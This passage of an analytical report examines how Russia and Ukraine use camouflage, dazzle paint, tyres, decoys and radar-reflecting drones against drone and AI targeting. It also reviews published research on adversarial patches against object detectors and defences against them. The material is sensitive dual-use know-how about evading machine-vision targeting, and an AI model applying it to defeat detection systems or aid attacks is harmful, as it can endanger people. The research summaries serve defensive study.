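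Moore didn't mention Russia or say why anyone had used the tyres, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) presented her remark as US military confirmation of Russia's purpose.

She was also talking about trained models, whereas the Neptune compares the scene with a stored picture. Tyres could therefore work against one system and not the other. A trained model may fail because its training images showed no tyres on wings, while image matching may fail because the aircraft has changed since the stored picture was taken. A newer picture might solve the second problem.

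Moore gave no test results, and there seems to be no public report of a missile turning away from a tyre-covered aircraft. Crews also have to remove the tyres before each flight and put them back afterwards, and the tyres would feed any fire that a small drone started.

### Stripes on trucks

The first reports of striped trucks came at the end of May 2026. The news site Defense Express reported a striped KAMAZ truck on 30 May, according to Khomenko in *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*. By 1 June, Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, had described two patterns on KAMAZ and Ural trucks. One had broad, mostly straight stripes and the other had swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both covered most of the truck, including the wheels.

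RFE/RL suggested that the swirls might show the patterns already evolving. But both patterns were in circulation within about two days of the first report, so the swirls probably appeared too soon to be a response to retrained Ukrainian software. The pictures came from social media, and nobody seems to have published a count of the painted trucks.

At the time, Ukraine was using drones to attack Russian supply routes far behind the front. *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026) reports strikes on cargo trucks, fuel tankers and railway wagons up to 150 miles (240 km) away. The Hornet, a polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000, was central to the campaign.

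The claim that Russia painted the trucks to confuse Hornets comes mainly from Russian military bloggers on Telegram. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) makes the same claim but attributes it only to "available information". One of the bloggers doubted that the paint would affect modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article.

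James Patton Rogers, a drone warfare expert at Cornell University, told France 24 that the stripes were "almost certainly" meant to complicate drone targeting. His inference is reasonable, since the stripes make a truck easier for people to see and have no other obvious use. But Russia does not seem to have published an official explanation.

### Why unfamiliar paint might work

Experts think the stripes make trucks look unlike the images the software was trained on. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that obvious cues for such software would include forest green paint and the "Z" that Russia puts on its vehicles. Engineers also have to make the software strict enough that a model trained on military buses does not flag school buses. This strictness probably makes it more likely to miss a military truck in unfamiliar colours.

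Unlike computed patterns, stripes require no access to a model, which probably suited Russia. Its forces had captured a Hornet, but without the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. But the painter can't predict whether the software will miss the truck, give it the wrong label, or still recognise it from its cab and wheels.

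The effect could be large or very small, judging by the control patterns in aerial tests by Woo and Lee and by Shrestha and colleagues. However, neither team tried stripes over a whole truck.

The stripes also have to be visible to the camera. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) says that Hornets usually fly about 200 metres up. At that distance, a camera with an 84-degree lens and a picture 1,920 pixels wide would show about 5 pixels per metre. An 8-metre truck would span about 43 pixels, and a stripe 30 centimetres wide would span less than 2.

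If the software then shrank the picture to 416 pixels across, the stripes would blend into grey. A model trained on green trucks might still detect a grey one less reliably, but the stripe pattern would no longer matter. The Hornet's camera specifications don't seem to be public, and a longer lens would show the stripes from farther away.

### How much the drones recognised by themselves

The stripes can only work this way if a drone relies on software to find its target. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could lock onto a target, but still relied on people to distinguish targets.

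Even locking on was unreliable. Footage published in January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 lock onto an armoured vehicle, swerve at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. In May 2025 a Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said it had trouble with moving targets. The cameras on small attack drones couldn't recognise a target from 500 metres.

One exception was a drone Russia was testing, which reportedly detected, classified and selected targets without an operator authorising the strike. Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day.

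By summer 2026 Ukraine was using AI much more widely. Janes (2026) quotes a defence source who said Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or over 100 a day. Most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. Janes also says the Hornet's optical system is designed to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

This doesn't show that software chose most of the targets, since AI guidance can also mean that an operator chooses a truck and the drone keeps following it after jamming cuts the link. Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* says that Hornet operators can confirm or adjust targets that the onboard software has identified. In July 2026, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* stated that remote human operators still flew the drones on the battlefield.

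A spokesman for Brave1, Ukraine's defence technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. Brave1 has an interest in saying so, but the statement is consistent with Janes's description, because a drone may be able to attack by itself even if its users don't let it. No published figures show how often operators find the target themselves and how often they only approve one the software has flagged.

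### Harder for software to find, easier for people

That division of work matters because stripes affect software and people in opposite ways. Suppose the software flags a truck with probability f, and the operator notices a truck that the software has missed with probability v. The chance that one or the other finds it is

P = f + (1 − f) × v

Stripes probably lower f and raise v. The 70% in the table is the Ukrainian defence ministry's figure for the share of equipment its recognition software detects in video. The other inputs are invented.

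| Truck | Operator | Software flags it (f) | Operator notices a missed truck (v) | Found (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Watching one drone closely | 70% | 50% | 85% |
| Striped | Watching one drone closely | 40% | 80% | 88% |
| Plain | Supervising many drones | 70% | 5% | 72% |
| Striped | Supervising many drones | 40% | 10% | 46% |

With these numbers, the stripes are a slight disadvantage to the truck when an operator watches closely and a large advantage when the operator mostly waits for alerts. Newdick likewise thinks such paint is useful only where Ukrainian operators are unlikely to see the truck, even through a camera.

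Thermal cameras could remove much of the paint's benefit. Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that the paint would offer very little protection if they relied mainly on heat. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, said that the paint's effectiveness would also depend on whether it reduced the truck's heat signature.

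Defense Express raised a less convincing objection. Navies developed "dazzle" paint in the First World War to make a ship's speed, heading and distance hard to judge, and target recognition software doesn't rely on those measurements. That is true, but the experts who think stripes might work give a different reason, which is that the pattern is unfamiliar.

Any advantage may also be short-lived. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas thinks the paint may be more effective than many people realise, but only until engineers retrain the software on thousands of images of striped trucks. Newdick adds that Ukraine could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on the pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle. That error could kill people, because civilians share many of the roads where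 Hornets look for targets.

### What happened to the striped trucks

Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Army TV that his drones would hit "zebras, ostriches or rhinoceroses" alike, according to ta3's *„Zebry“ na fronte* (2026). He said the paint would not stop Ukraine from destroying the trucks. Kolesnyk has a motive to play down a Russian countermeasure, and he was talking about how accurately drones hit a target, not whether software can find it.

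As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published footage of a strike on a striped truck or a count of such trucks destroyed, and the Hornet's maker does not seem to have said how its software handles them. Brave1's spokesman said that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but declined to give specifics.

In *Ukraine uses AI-guided drones to disrupt Russian supply lines*, Copeland and Brown cite an analyst who confirmed the destruction of 150 vehicles more than 20 km behind the front, but the figure doesn't separate striped vehicles from plain ones.

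As with masks in arrest records, even a count of destroyed striped trucks would mean little unless we also knew how many were on the road and whether Russia had kept them on safer routes.

The photographs show that Russia painted some trucks and covered some aircraft with tyres, and roughly when, but not why it did so or whether it worked. The experts explain how a model could fail, but none reports testing a Hornet's software on a striped truck.

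Russia's adoption of these measures doesn't prove that they work either. Its crews had earlier loaded trucks with logs as makeshift armour, and armies under attack often try cheap protection before knowing whether it works. Paint costs so little compared with a truck and its cargo that Russia could sensibly keep using it even if it saved only one truck in a hundred.

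## Decoys in the war in Ukraine

Decoys are better documented than striped trucks or tyres on bombers, because a drone that hits a dummy usually films its approach and the army that built the dummy has a strong incentive to publicise the wasted weapon. The opposing army also publicises the dummies it has recognised. Since each side publishes the cases that make it look good, outsiders can't tell how often decoys work overall.

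A decoy is an appearing attack, meaning that it presents a target that isn't there, so it only has to convince once. In most known cases from Ukraine it had to convince a person, either an operator watching drone video or an air defence crew reading a radar. Those cases are weak evidence of how well decoys fool image-recognition models, which may respond to different details.

### Dummies for people watching video

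In the summer of 2022 Ukraine deployed wooden decoys of advanced US rocket launchers, The Washington Post reported. Russian drones filmed the decoys and sent their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. A senior Ukrainian official said the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibrs in a few weeks, and that Ukraine was building more. The newspaper saw photographs of the decoys, but the missile count comes from that one anonymous official, who had reason to give a high figure.

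Some indirect evidence supports it. The United States had sent 16 HIMARS launchers, and the Pentagon said all were accounted for, but a US diplomat told the newspaper that Russia had claimed to hit more than 16. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War thought that hits on decoys might explain part of the difference. Russia also exaggerates its results in general, so the excess claims don't show how many missiles hit wooden decoys.

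Ukrainian companies and volunteers now make decoys of everything from mortars to air defence systems. Euromaidan Press, summarising reporting by *The Times*, says Britain has sent flat-packed cut-outs of tanks and air defence systems. It also says Russian drones and satellites can now tell traditional inflatable dummies from real equipment.

The best-confirmed hit on a dummy came on 26 January 2026, when a Russian BM-35 attack drone struck a full-size copy of an F-16 fighter at Kanatove airfield, about 125 miles (200 km) behind the front. SOFX's *Russia's Rubicon Drone Unit Strikes Decoy F-16 at Ukrainian Airfield* (2026) reports that the Russian unit confirmed the aircraft was a decoy. Armies seldom admit such mistakes, so this admission is more convincing than a Ukrainian claim would be. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Tricks Russian Starlink Drones Into Striking Inflatable F-16* says Moscow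 claimed to have hit a real F-16, so the Russian accounts may have differed. The headline also mentions Starlink, a satellite internet service. If the drone had a live link, a person was probably watching the video and chose the dummy as the target.

Russia had already hit a copy of a Su-25 attack aircraft at another Ukrainian base, Dolgintsevo, according to TWZ's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy*. Real aircraft had burned there in the preceding months, so a drone crew had good reason to expect another.

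Russian dummies on the ground also seem to be meant mainly to fool people. In December 2026, Ukraine's 42nd Brigade published video of a dummy Kozerog launcher. The brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, said in Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* that Ukrainian drone crews search for the gun after Russian artillery fires. They may first find a dummy in plain view, while the real weapon is under much better cover nearby. In another case, Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had just fired and hid the working tank in a separate shelter.

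A dummy of this kind doesn't have to be very convincing. Suppose a drone crew finds the real gun with probability r, finds the dummy with probability d, and recognises the dummy as a fake with probability s. If the crew strikes whatever it finds and believes, the share of strikes that the dummy absorbs is

W = d(1 − s) ÷ [r + d(1 − s)]

With invented values of 20% for r, 90% for d and 50% for s, W is 0.45 ÷ 0.65, or about 69%. The crew recognises the dummy half the time, but the dummy still draws more than two-thirds of the strikes because it is so much easier to find. But crews who know that real guns stand near dummies can treat a recognised dummy as a clue and search around it.

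The 42nd Brigade could describe only the dummies it had recognised. Russian accounts have the opposite bias. A battalion chief of staff with the call sign Irgiz said his soldiers took mannequins in camouflage into the city of Kostiantynivka, and that this helped the advance. The claim appeared in the army newspaper Krasnaya Zvezda and then in Lenta.ru's *Офицер рассказал о помогшем продвижению российских войск трюке с манекенами в камуфляже* (2026).

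Decoys may help even when the operator suspects that a target is fake. Talanov, who makes inflatable copies of Soviet-era equipment, argues in UNITED24 Media's *How This 100-Year-Old War Trick Is Outsmarting Russian Drones in Ukraine* that doubt slows the decision whether to strike, especially if troops keep moving the dummies. He has an interest in selling decoys, but his argument is sensible, because a launcher that can drive off in a few minutes gains a lot from a short delay.

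### Drones that look armed on radar

Since 2024 Russia has also sent cheap decoy drones alongside its Shaheds, the Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that it now builds itself as the Geran. The two main types of decoy are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Both carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose material bends radar waves more strongly towards its centre. The ball focuses an incoming wave onto a small reflector on its far side, which sends it back the way it came. The echo is much stronger than a small foam aircraft would normally produce, and Ukrainian News' *Russian Armed Forces launch about 50% of false targets for air defense* explains that this makes a Parodiya look like a much larger Shahed on radar.

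According to that article, which relies on Ukrainian Air Force data, decoys made up as much as half of a single mass launch. On 8 September 2025, official sources began publishing the approximate number of armed drones in each attack. The table shows what these figures imply.

| Month | Drones launched | Approximate share of decoys |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 42% |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 42% |
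| November 2025 | 5,447 | 38% |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 40% |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | 37% |
| March 2026 | 6,462 | 37% |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 34% |

The 2025 figures come from Anokhin (2026), *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*. The February and March figures come from the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, and the April figures come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*. Anokhin also estimates figures for January to August 2025, but these assume almost the same share every month, so they can't show a trend.

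The share of decoys seems to have fallen slightly, from about two in five to one in three. The open-source analyst Clément Molin estimated 30–40% for May 2026, according to Militarnyi's *OSINT*. These numbers probably all depend heavily on Ukrainian counts, and many of the nightly ones are suspiciously round, such as 300 or 400 armed drones. Crews also can't easily count decoys that look like Shaheds on their screens.

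The mix of armed drones and decoys also varies from night to night. Anokhin says the armed share is usually lower in mass attacks and can reach 80% in small ones. On the night of 5–6 December 2025, about 300 of 653 drones were armed.

Jet-powered attack drones may be pushing the share of decoys down further. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that in a week of late November, Ukraine shot down 77% of the jets and stopped 91% of the other drones, while 255 jets and about 70 others got through. Russia must therefore have launched roughly 1,100 jets and 800 other drones. If none of the jets was a decoy, decoys made up at most about 40% of the total. On one night soon afterwards, 52 of 77 drones were jets (Vivdych, 2026, *Jet drones made up 52 of 77 in Russia's overnight wave*), so decoys could have made up no more than a third. A slow foam drone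 presumably can't pass for a jet on a radar that measures speed. Russia hasn't given up the older decoys, though. NV's *Russia attacks Ukraine with 433 drones, 64 of them jet-powered* (2026) lists both the Gerbera and the Parodiya in a raid on the night before 1 November.

Counting decoys as interceptions overstates how well air defence stops armed drones. In December 2025 Ukraine stopped 4,245 of 5,131 drones, or 83%. If all 886 hits came from the 3,065 armed drones, Ukraine stopped only 71% of the armed ones.

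It is harder to tell whether decoys help the armed drones get through. On the night of 26–27 December, Russia launched 519 drones, 300 of them armed, and about 8% of the armed drones (25) hit something. On 17 December the figure was 72.5%. Large raids, which contain the most decoys, generally had the lowest hit rates, whereas one would expect higher rates if decoys simply helped armed drones get through. But Anokhin explains that some large raids flew deep into Ukraine, while strikes near the front left defenders less time to react. Large raids also usually accompany missiles, and their more important purpose is to exhaust the defences before the missiles arrive, which decoys can help do even when few drones hit anything.

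Even a crew that recognises a Gerbera can't always ignore it. Some carry explosives, as Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian Air Force warned in Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*. One type has a live camera that helps Russia locate air defences in the drone's last moments, according to AP's *Operation False Target*. UNITED24 Media's *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* describes a Gerbera shot down in February 2026 with a mount for a smaller attack drone, and Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new decoy drone is all Chinese parts* describes a newer decoy that can carry a 15-kilogram warhead. As more decoys gain a second use, recognising them helps defenders less.

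Ukraine also uses decoy drones against Russian air defences. Euromaidan Press' *Russians discover Ukraine uses decoy drones, just like them* reports that a Russian Telegram channel published pictures of what appeared to be a Ukrainian decoy drone in Crimea on 5 October, the day before Ukraine hit a refinery there.

### What a decoy costs the defender

The usual argument for decoys is the exchange ratio, which compares what the defender spends on a decoy with what the attacker paid for it:

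E = n × i ÷ d

Here n is the number of interceptors the defender uses, i is the price of each interceptor, and d is the price of the decoy. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker.

Estimates of d vary. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* puts a Gerbera at $2,000 to $3,000 and a Shahed at $50,000 to $70,000. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, says only that Russian decoys cost less than $10,000. Maurin prices a Western anti-aircraft missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, and the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that hunts other drones, at $2,500. Using $500,000 for the missile gives these ratios:

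| Defender's response | $2,500 decoy | $10,000 decoy |
|---|---|---|
| One missile | 200 | 50 |
| One Sting | 1 | 0.25 |
| Two Stings | 2 | 0.5 |

Cheap interceptors therefore remove nearly all of the attacker's financial advantage, and can even reverse it.

The effect is as large for a whole raid. A raid of 60 armed drones at $60,000 each and 40 decoys at $2,500 each would cost Russia $3.7 million, with the decoys making up less than 3% of that. If Ukraine fired one missile at every drone, it would spend $50 million, including $20 million on decoys. With two Stings for every drone, it would spend $500,000, including $200,000 on decoys. Ukraine would still spend twice as much on the decoys as Russia did, but Russia would have spent seven times as much as Ukraine on the whole raid, leaving out the damage on the ground.

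Ukraine uses a mix of defences against drones. AP found that most drones crashed, were stopped by air defences or lost their way because of jamming, which costs very little per drone. An Air Force colonel quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) said that interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the drones that Ukraine destroyed by the end of winter 2026. The price of a Sting interceptor doesn't include its crew or the radar that guides them. Even with a cheap interceptor, a crew can't chase a Shahed while it is chasing a Gerbera.

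A shortage of interceptors can matter more than their price. Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell to 17% in April 2026, from an average of 37% in the first quarter. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung links the fall to a probable shortage of interceptors, including missiles for the US-made Patriot system, after heavy use in the Iran conflict. Decoy drones didn't cause that shortage, but it shows why a commander would not want to waste such a missile on a foam decoy.

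Exchange ratios on the ground are less certain because nobody seems to know what the dummies cost. Citing the British newspaper The Telegraph, Martelli (2026) reports in *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina* that an inflatable aircraft from China costs a few hundred dollars and that Ukraine spends thousands to hit one. If a $500 dummy draws a $6,000 Hornet, the ratio is 12 to 1.

But Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, cites Import Genius trade data showing that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of such dummies, mostly from China. That would buy 110,000 dummies at €1,000 each, but Martelli writes of hundreds of dummy tanks, aircraft and missile systems. Either many dummies cost far more than a few hundred dollars, or one of the reports is wrong. A higher price is plausible, since Brüggmann says that the newer inflatables imitate the heat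 and radio signals of real vehicles and can deceive radar. A €10,000 dummy would cost more than a single Hornet, but it could still be worth buying if it saved a real launcher.

### Has a decoy fooled image recognition?

To confirm such a case, somebody would have to show that software picked out a dummy as a target, with no person making the choice. No public report seems to do this. The nearest cases each lack something:

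- The drone that hit the dummy F-16 at Kanatove probably had an operator.
- The Lancet-3 that hit a pile of debris instead of an armoured vehicle made an automated error, but nobody had put the debris there to deceive it.
- Russia's Iskander ballistic missiles release small devices that send out radio signals to confuse radars and give off heat to attract interceptors, as Gluck (2022), in *Russia Deploys Missile Decoys in Ukraine*, describes. These are meant to deceive machines, but through radio and heat, and Gluck doesn't report whether they worked.

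The decoys most often connected with AI are the mannequins that appeared on roads in occupied Ukraine in November 2026. Russian troops dressed them as mobile fire teams, the small groups that shoot at drones. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that the Telegram channel Exilenova+, which published the pictures, called them "likely an attempt" to counter drones that find and attack targets by themselves. This is a guess about Russia's intent, and the mannequins could just as well be meant to fool human operators, since Ukrainian operators had been attacking real fire teams since at least May. They might also persuade a drone pilot to take another route. Militarnyi reports no strike on a mannequin.

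There have been few chances for a clear case of a decoy fooling an AI system acting alone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI systems in the war typically did not find, select and attack targets entirely on their own. That may be changing. A Russian drone chose its own target in Zaporizhzhia, and former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat makes a drone called the Bumblebee. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) says that the Bumblebee's AI helps it identify a target, lock on and steer into it, with or without a pilot.

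Software that flags vehicles for an operator may well have flagged many dummies without the public learning of the errors. The public would hear only that a drone hit a dummy if the operator agreed with the software, and would hear nothing if the operator disagreed.

Good dummies probably fool detection software at least some of the time. A detector learns what a launcher looks like from pictures, and a full-size copy is built to look the same. Faces printed on T-shirts fooled face detectors in much the same way. Patches lose their fine computed detail at a distance, but a dummy doesn't need such detail, and distance hides its flaws. The lack of evidence probably has more to do with what armies record and publish than with any special resistance in the software.

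In his article, Maurin makes the most detailed case for aiming decoys at automated systems. He fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine and discloses that he then founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys. His own evidence, however, is about deceiving people. On the night of 5 January 2025, he made a fake radio call, pretending to be inside a trench that his side feared it had lost. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker, with a third person who seemed to be a prisoner, and checking the trench. Their reaction showed that Russian troops were listening to the radio and held the position.

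From this Maurin argues that armies should aim deception at the whole chain of sensors, software and commanders. He judges a decoy by whether the enemy spends more on it than the deceiver did, and whether it gives the deceiver more freedom to act. He suggests that a new fake signal might fool a classifier at first, but that a system trained on confirmed examples would learn to label it as fake. Even then, the decoy might use up an analyst's attention or the software's capacity. Maurin calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result", and his company would benefit if armies believed it. The proposal fits a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, in which retraining a radar detector on corner reflectors undid the reflectors' effect, but it still needs a test on a real targeting system.

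### Kosovo in 1999

Decoys fooled well-equipped air forces long before drones had image recognition. When NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days in 1999, the Yugoslav army set out mock tanks and other dummy targets. People chose NATO's targets, and its pilots flew above 15,000 feet (4,600 metres) for much of the campaign and often saw the targets only from a distance.

What they hit is still disputed. At the end of the war, the Pentagon estimated the damage to the Yugoslav army in Kosovo. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, gave lower figures in September 1999 after an investigation. In May 2000, Newsweek published far lower figures, which it said came from a suppressed US Air Force report.

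| Equipment hit | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO, September 1999 | Report described by Newsweek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The last two columns differ partly because NATO accepted pilots' claims supported by other evidence, such as cockpit video, while the Newsweek figures covered destruction that investigators could verify on the ground. NATO argued that Yugoslav forces had had time to remove their wrecks. The true number of tanks could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 93.

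The number of dummies hit is even less certain. The gap between the counts can't serve as an estimate, because it also includes misses, repeated hits on one vehicle and towed-away wrecks. A pilot fooled by a dummy would have reported a tank, and a burnt frame of wood and plastic leaves investigators little to find.

NATO could send investigators into Kosovo after the war, but neither side in Ukraine can inspect most of what it hits behind the other's lines. Claims about missiles wasted on decoys in Ukraine therefore deserve at least as much doubt as the claims made about Kosovo. Small drones also film their targets from much closer than NATO's bombers did, so a decoy that looked real from 15,000 feet might look fake in a drone's video.

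### Ruses and perfidy

The law of war permits decoys, mainly under Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine. The article lists camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as lawful ruses. Wooden launchers, inflatable aircraft, mannequins in uniform and drones that imitate a Shahed are all lawful ruses of this kind.

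The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means making an enemy believe that the law entitles someone to protection, or obliges the enemy to give it, in order to betray that trust. Soldiers commit it if they attack after pretending to surrender or to be wounded or civilians. Separate rules prohibit misuse of the red cross and similar emblems, so an army may disguise a rocket launcher as a pile of logs but not as an ambulance.

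The definition is harder to apply when a pattern deceives only software. For example, a pattern could make a model label a rocket launcher as an ambulance, although a person would still see a launcher. The treaty concerns an adversary's trust, and it is unclear whether a model's wrong label counts.

A lawful decoy can still endanger civilians, because armies build decoys to draw fire. A dummy launcher beside a block of flats, for example, could bring a missile there. The same dummy in an empty field may instead save a city from a missile, as the military analyst Rob Lee told The Washington Post. The Protocol requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control from the effects of attacks.

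## Defences and how long a working trick lasts

Few of the systems tested so far had defences designed against patterns or disguises. Operators can add them by covering the pattern in the image before the detector runs, training the detector on images that include such attacks, adding a different kind of sensor, or having a person check doubtful cases. Attackers can respond to each of these defences, so the value of a trick depends partly on how soon the operator notices it and updates the software.

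### Finding and masking the pattern

A masking defence searches each picture for an area that looks like a computed pattern and fills it in, often with black. The detector then has to find the person from whatever is still visible.

Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared 11 defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (August 2025). They ran 13 published attack methods against 11 detectors, with full knowledge of each detector, and produced 94 patches. They then pasted these into photographs from two public collections to make 94,000 pictures. The table covers the nine defences that offer no mathematical guarantee, and gives the detectors' average precision for people across all the hiding attacks, the lowest score for any combination of attack and detector, and the computing time per picture.

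| Defence | Average | Lowest | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | – |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76% | 41% | 32 s |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 72% | 30% | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 63% | 27% | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 59% | 19% | 3.4 s |
| Zmask | 57% | 6% | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56% | 12% | 12 s |

Every defence helped on average, but some are far too slow for live video. PAD took about 32 seconds to process one frame, and a camera filming 30 frames a second would record about 960 new frames in that time. NutNet could process about 14 frames a second, which may be enough for a tracker.

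NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but another defence restored more detections. Larger patches were easier to find, yet the defences were worse at restoring detection of the people behind them, probably because masking a large patch covers more of the person.

The researchers then printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at five light levels and at angles up to 90 degrees to either side. The patches weakened with distance, and average precision rose from 60% to 85% by 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the patches and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera, where precision was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

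PAD did much worse against printed patches than its score on digital ones suggested, and several other defences overtook it. It found the patches but also tended to mistake people for patches and mask them, which hid them from the detector as the attacker wanted. If it did the same to people in ordinary clothes, the detector would miss more of them even without an attack.

The test with printed patches produced only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, across all the distances, angles and light levels. Zheng and colleagues leave patterns on clothes and cars for future work, so the test gives little evidence of how well the defences would work when a shirt folds.

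An attacker who knows about a masking defence can optimise a pattern to fool both the defence and the detector. This easily defeated SAC. LGS detects sharp changes between neighbouring pixels, so a smoother pattern can get past it. PAD held up well because it relies on a large, complex model that is hard to optimise against, and DIFFender resisted partly because it uses random noise. Zmask and Jedi detect properties that a patch needs in order to work, so removing those properties also weakens the patch. But PAD and DIFFender are the two slowest defences in the table, and Zmask has the lowest worst-case score.

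Patches that resemble a dog or a cartoon also get past most masks. SAC made no difference against one type, but that type was much weaker to begin with. It lowered the detectors' average precision only to 73%, compared with 34% for the patch by Thys and colleagues.

The other two defences are "certified", meaning they are proven to work against patches up to a given number and size. With one patch in the picture, they brought average precision to about 70%, compared with 86–87% for NutNet. One of them tries possible patch positions, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

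### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. In ordinary training, engineers choose the weights θ that give the smallest average error on labelled pictures. Here they choose the weights that give the smallest error after an attacker has done as much damage as possible:

minimise over θ: average of [ maximum over δ of Loss(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a picture, y is its correct labels and δ is the change that the attacker may make. The inner step is the same kind of search that a patch designer performs, but the engineers run it during training.

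Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, used this method to protect a detector against both patches and patterned clothing. Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against clothing, and larger patches disrupted the training. Their program instead does the following for each picture:

1. It chooses a random place for a square patch inside the box around an object. Half the objects get no patch, so that the detector still learns what ordinary ones look like.
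2. It divides the square into 64 smaller ones and keeps the half in which a change would affect the error most.
3. It computes a visible pattern for those squares, plus noise over the whole picture that is too faint for people to notice.
4. It updates the weights using the altered picture.

The program reuses calculations between steps, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training. The table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision in detecting people. The first two columns come from photographs and the other three from computer-drawn figures placed in real scenes.

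| Defence | Photographs, no pattern | Patch by Thys | Drawn figures, no pattern | Textured clothing | Camouflage-style clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 86.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 81.1% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 88.1% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 92.5% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 92.5% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

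Li and colleagues computed each attack with full knowledge of the defended system. That probably explains most of the difference between NAPGuard's score here and its score in the benchmark, where the attackers ignored the defence. All the masking defences failed against patterned clothing. Even a perfect mask might not have helped much, since it would have covered most of the person.

The results also depend on the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT reached only 16.8% against textured clothing. The only physical check used four videos from the clothing's designers. Li and colleagues report that the retrained detector found the wearer in most frames, but they give no count.

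These scores already account for an attacker who recomputes the pattern against the retrained detector. An attacker who can't obtain the detector would presumably do worse. In further tests, two patches designed to work across different models had almost no effect on the retrained detector.

### Why paint does not hide heat

An ordinary camera records reflected light, so paint changes the image it produces. A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm. Its image has a single brightness channel and no colour, which is why *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) concludes that hot or cold materials can't directly reproduce patterns designed for visible light.

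The radiation that reaches the camera from each square metre of an opaque surface is approximately

M = εσT⁴ + (1 − ε)σTₛ⁴

where T is the temperature of the surface and Tₛ that of its surroundings, both in kelvin, and σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸). Emissivity, ε, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a material gives off heat radiation. The first term is what the surface emits and the second is what it reflects.

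Most ordinary paints and fabrics have an emissivity of about 0.9 whatever their colour, so black and white stripes at the same temperature look nearly the same to a thermal camera. A warm engine stays visible behind them. A designer has to vary either the temperature or the emissivity to make a pattern that shows up on a thermal camera.

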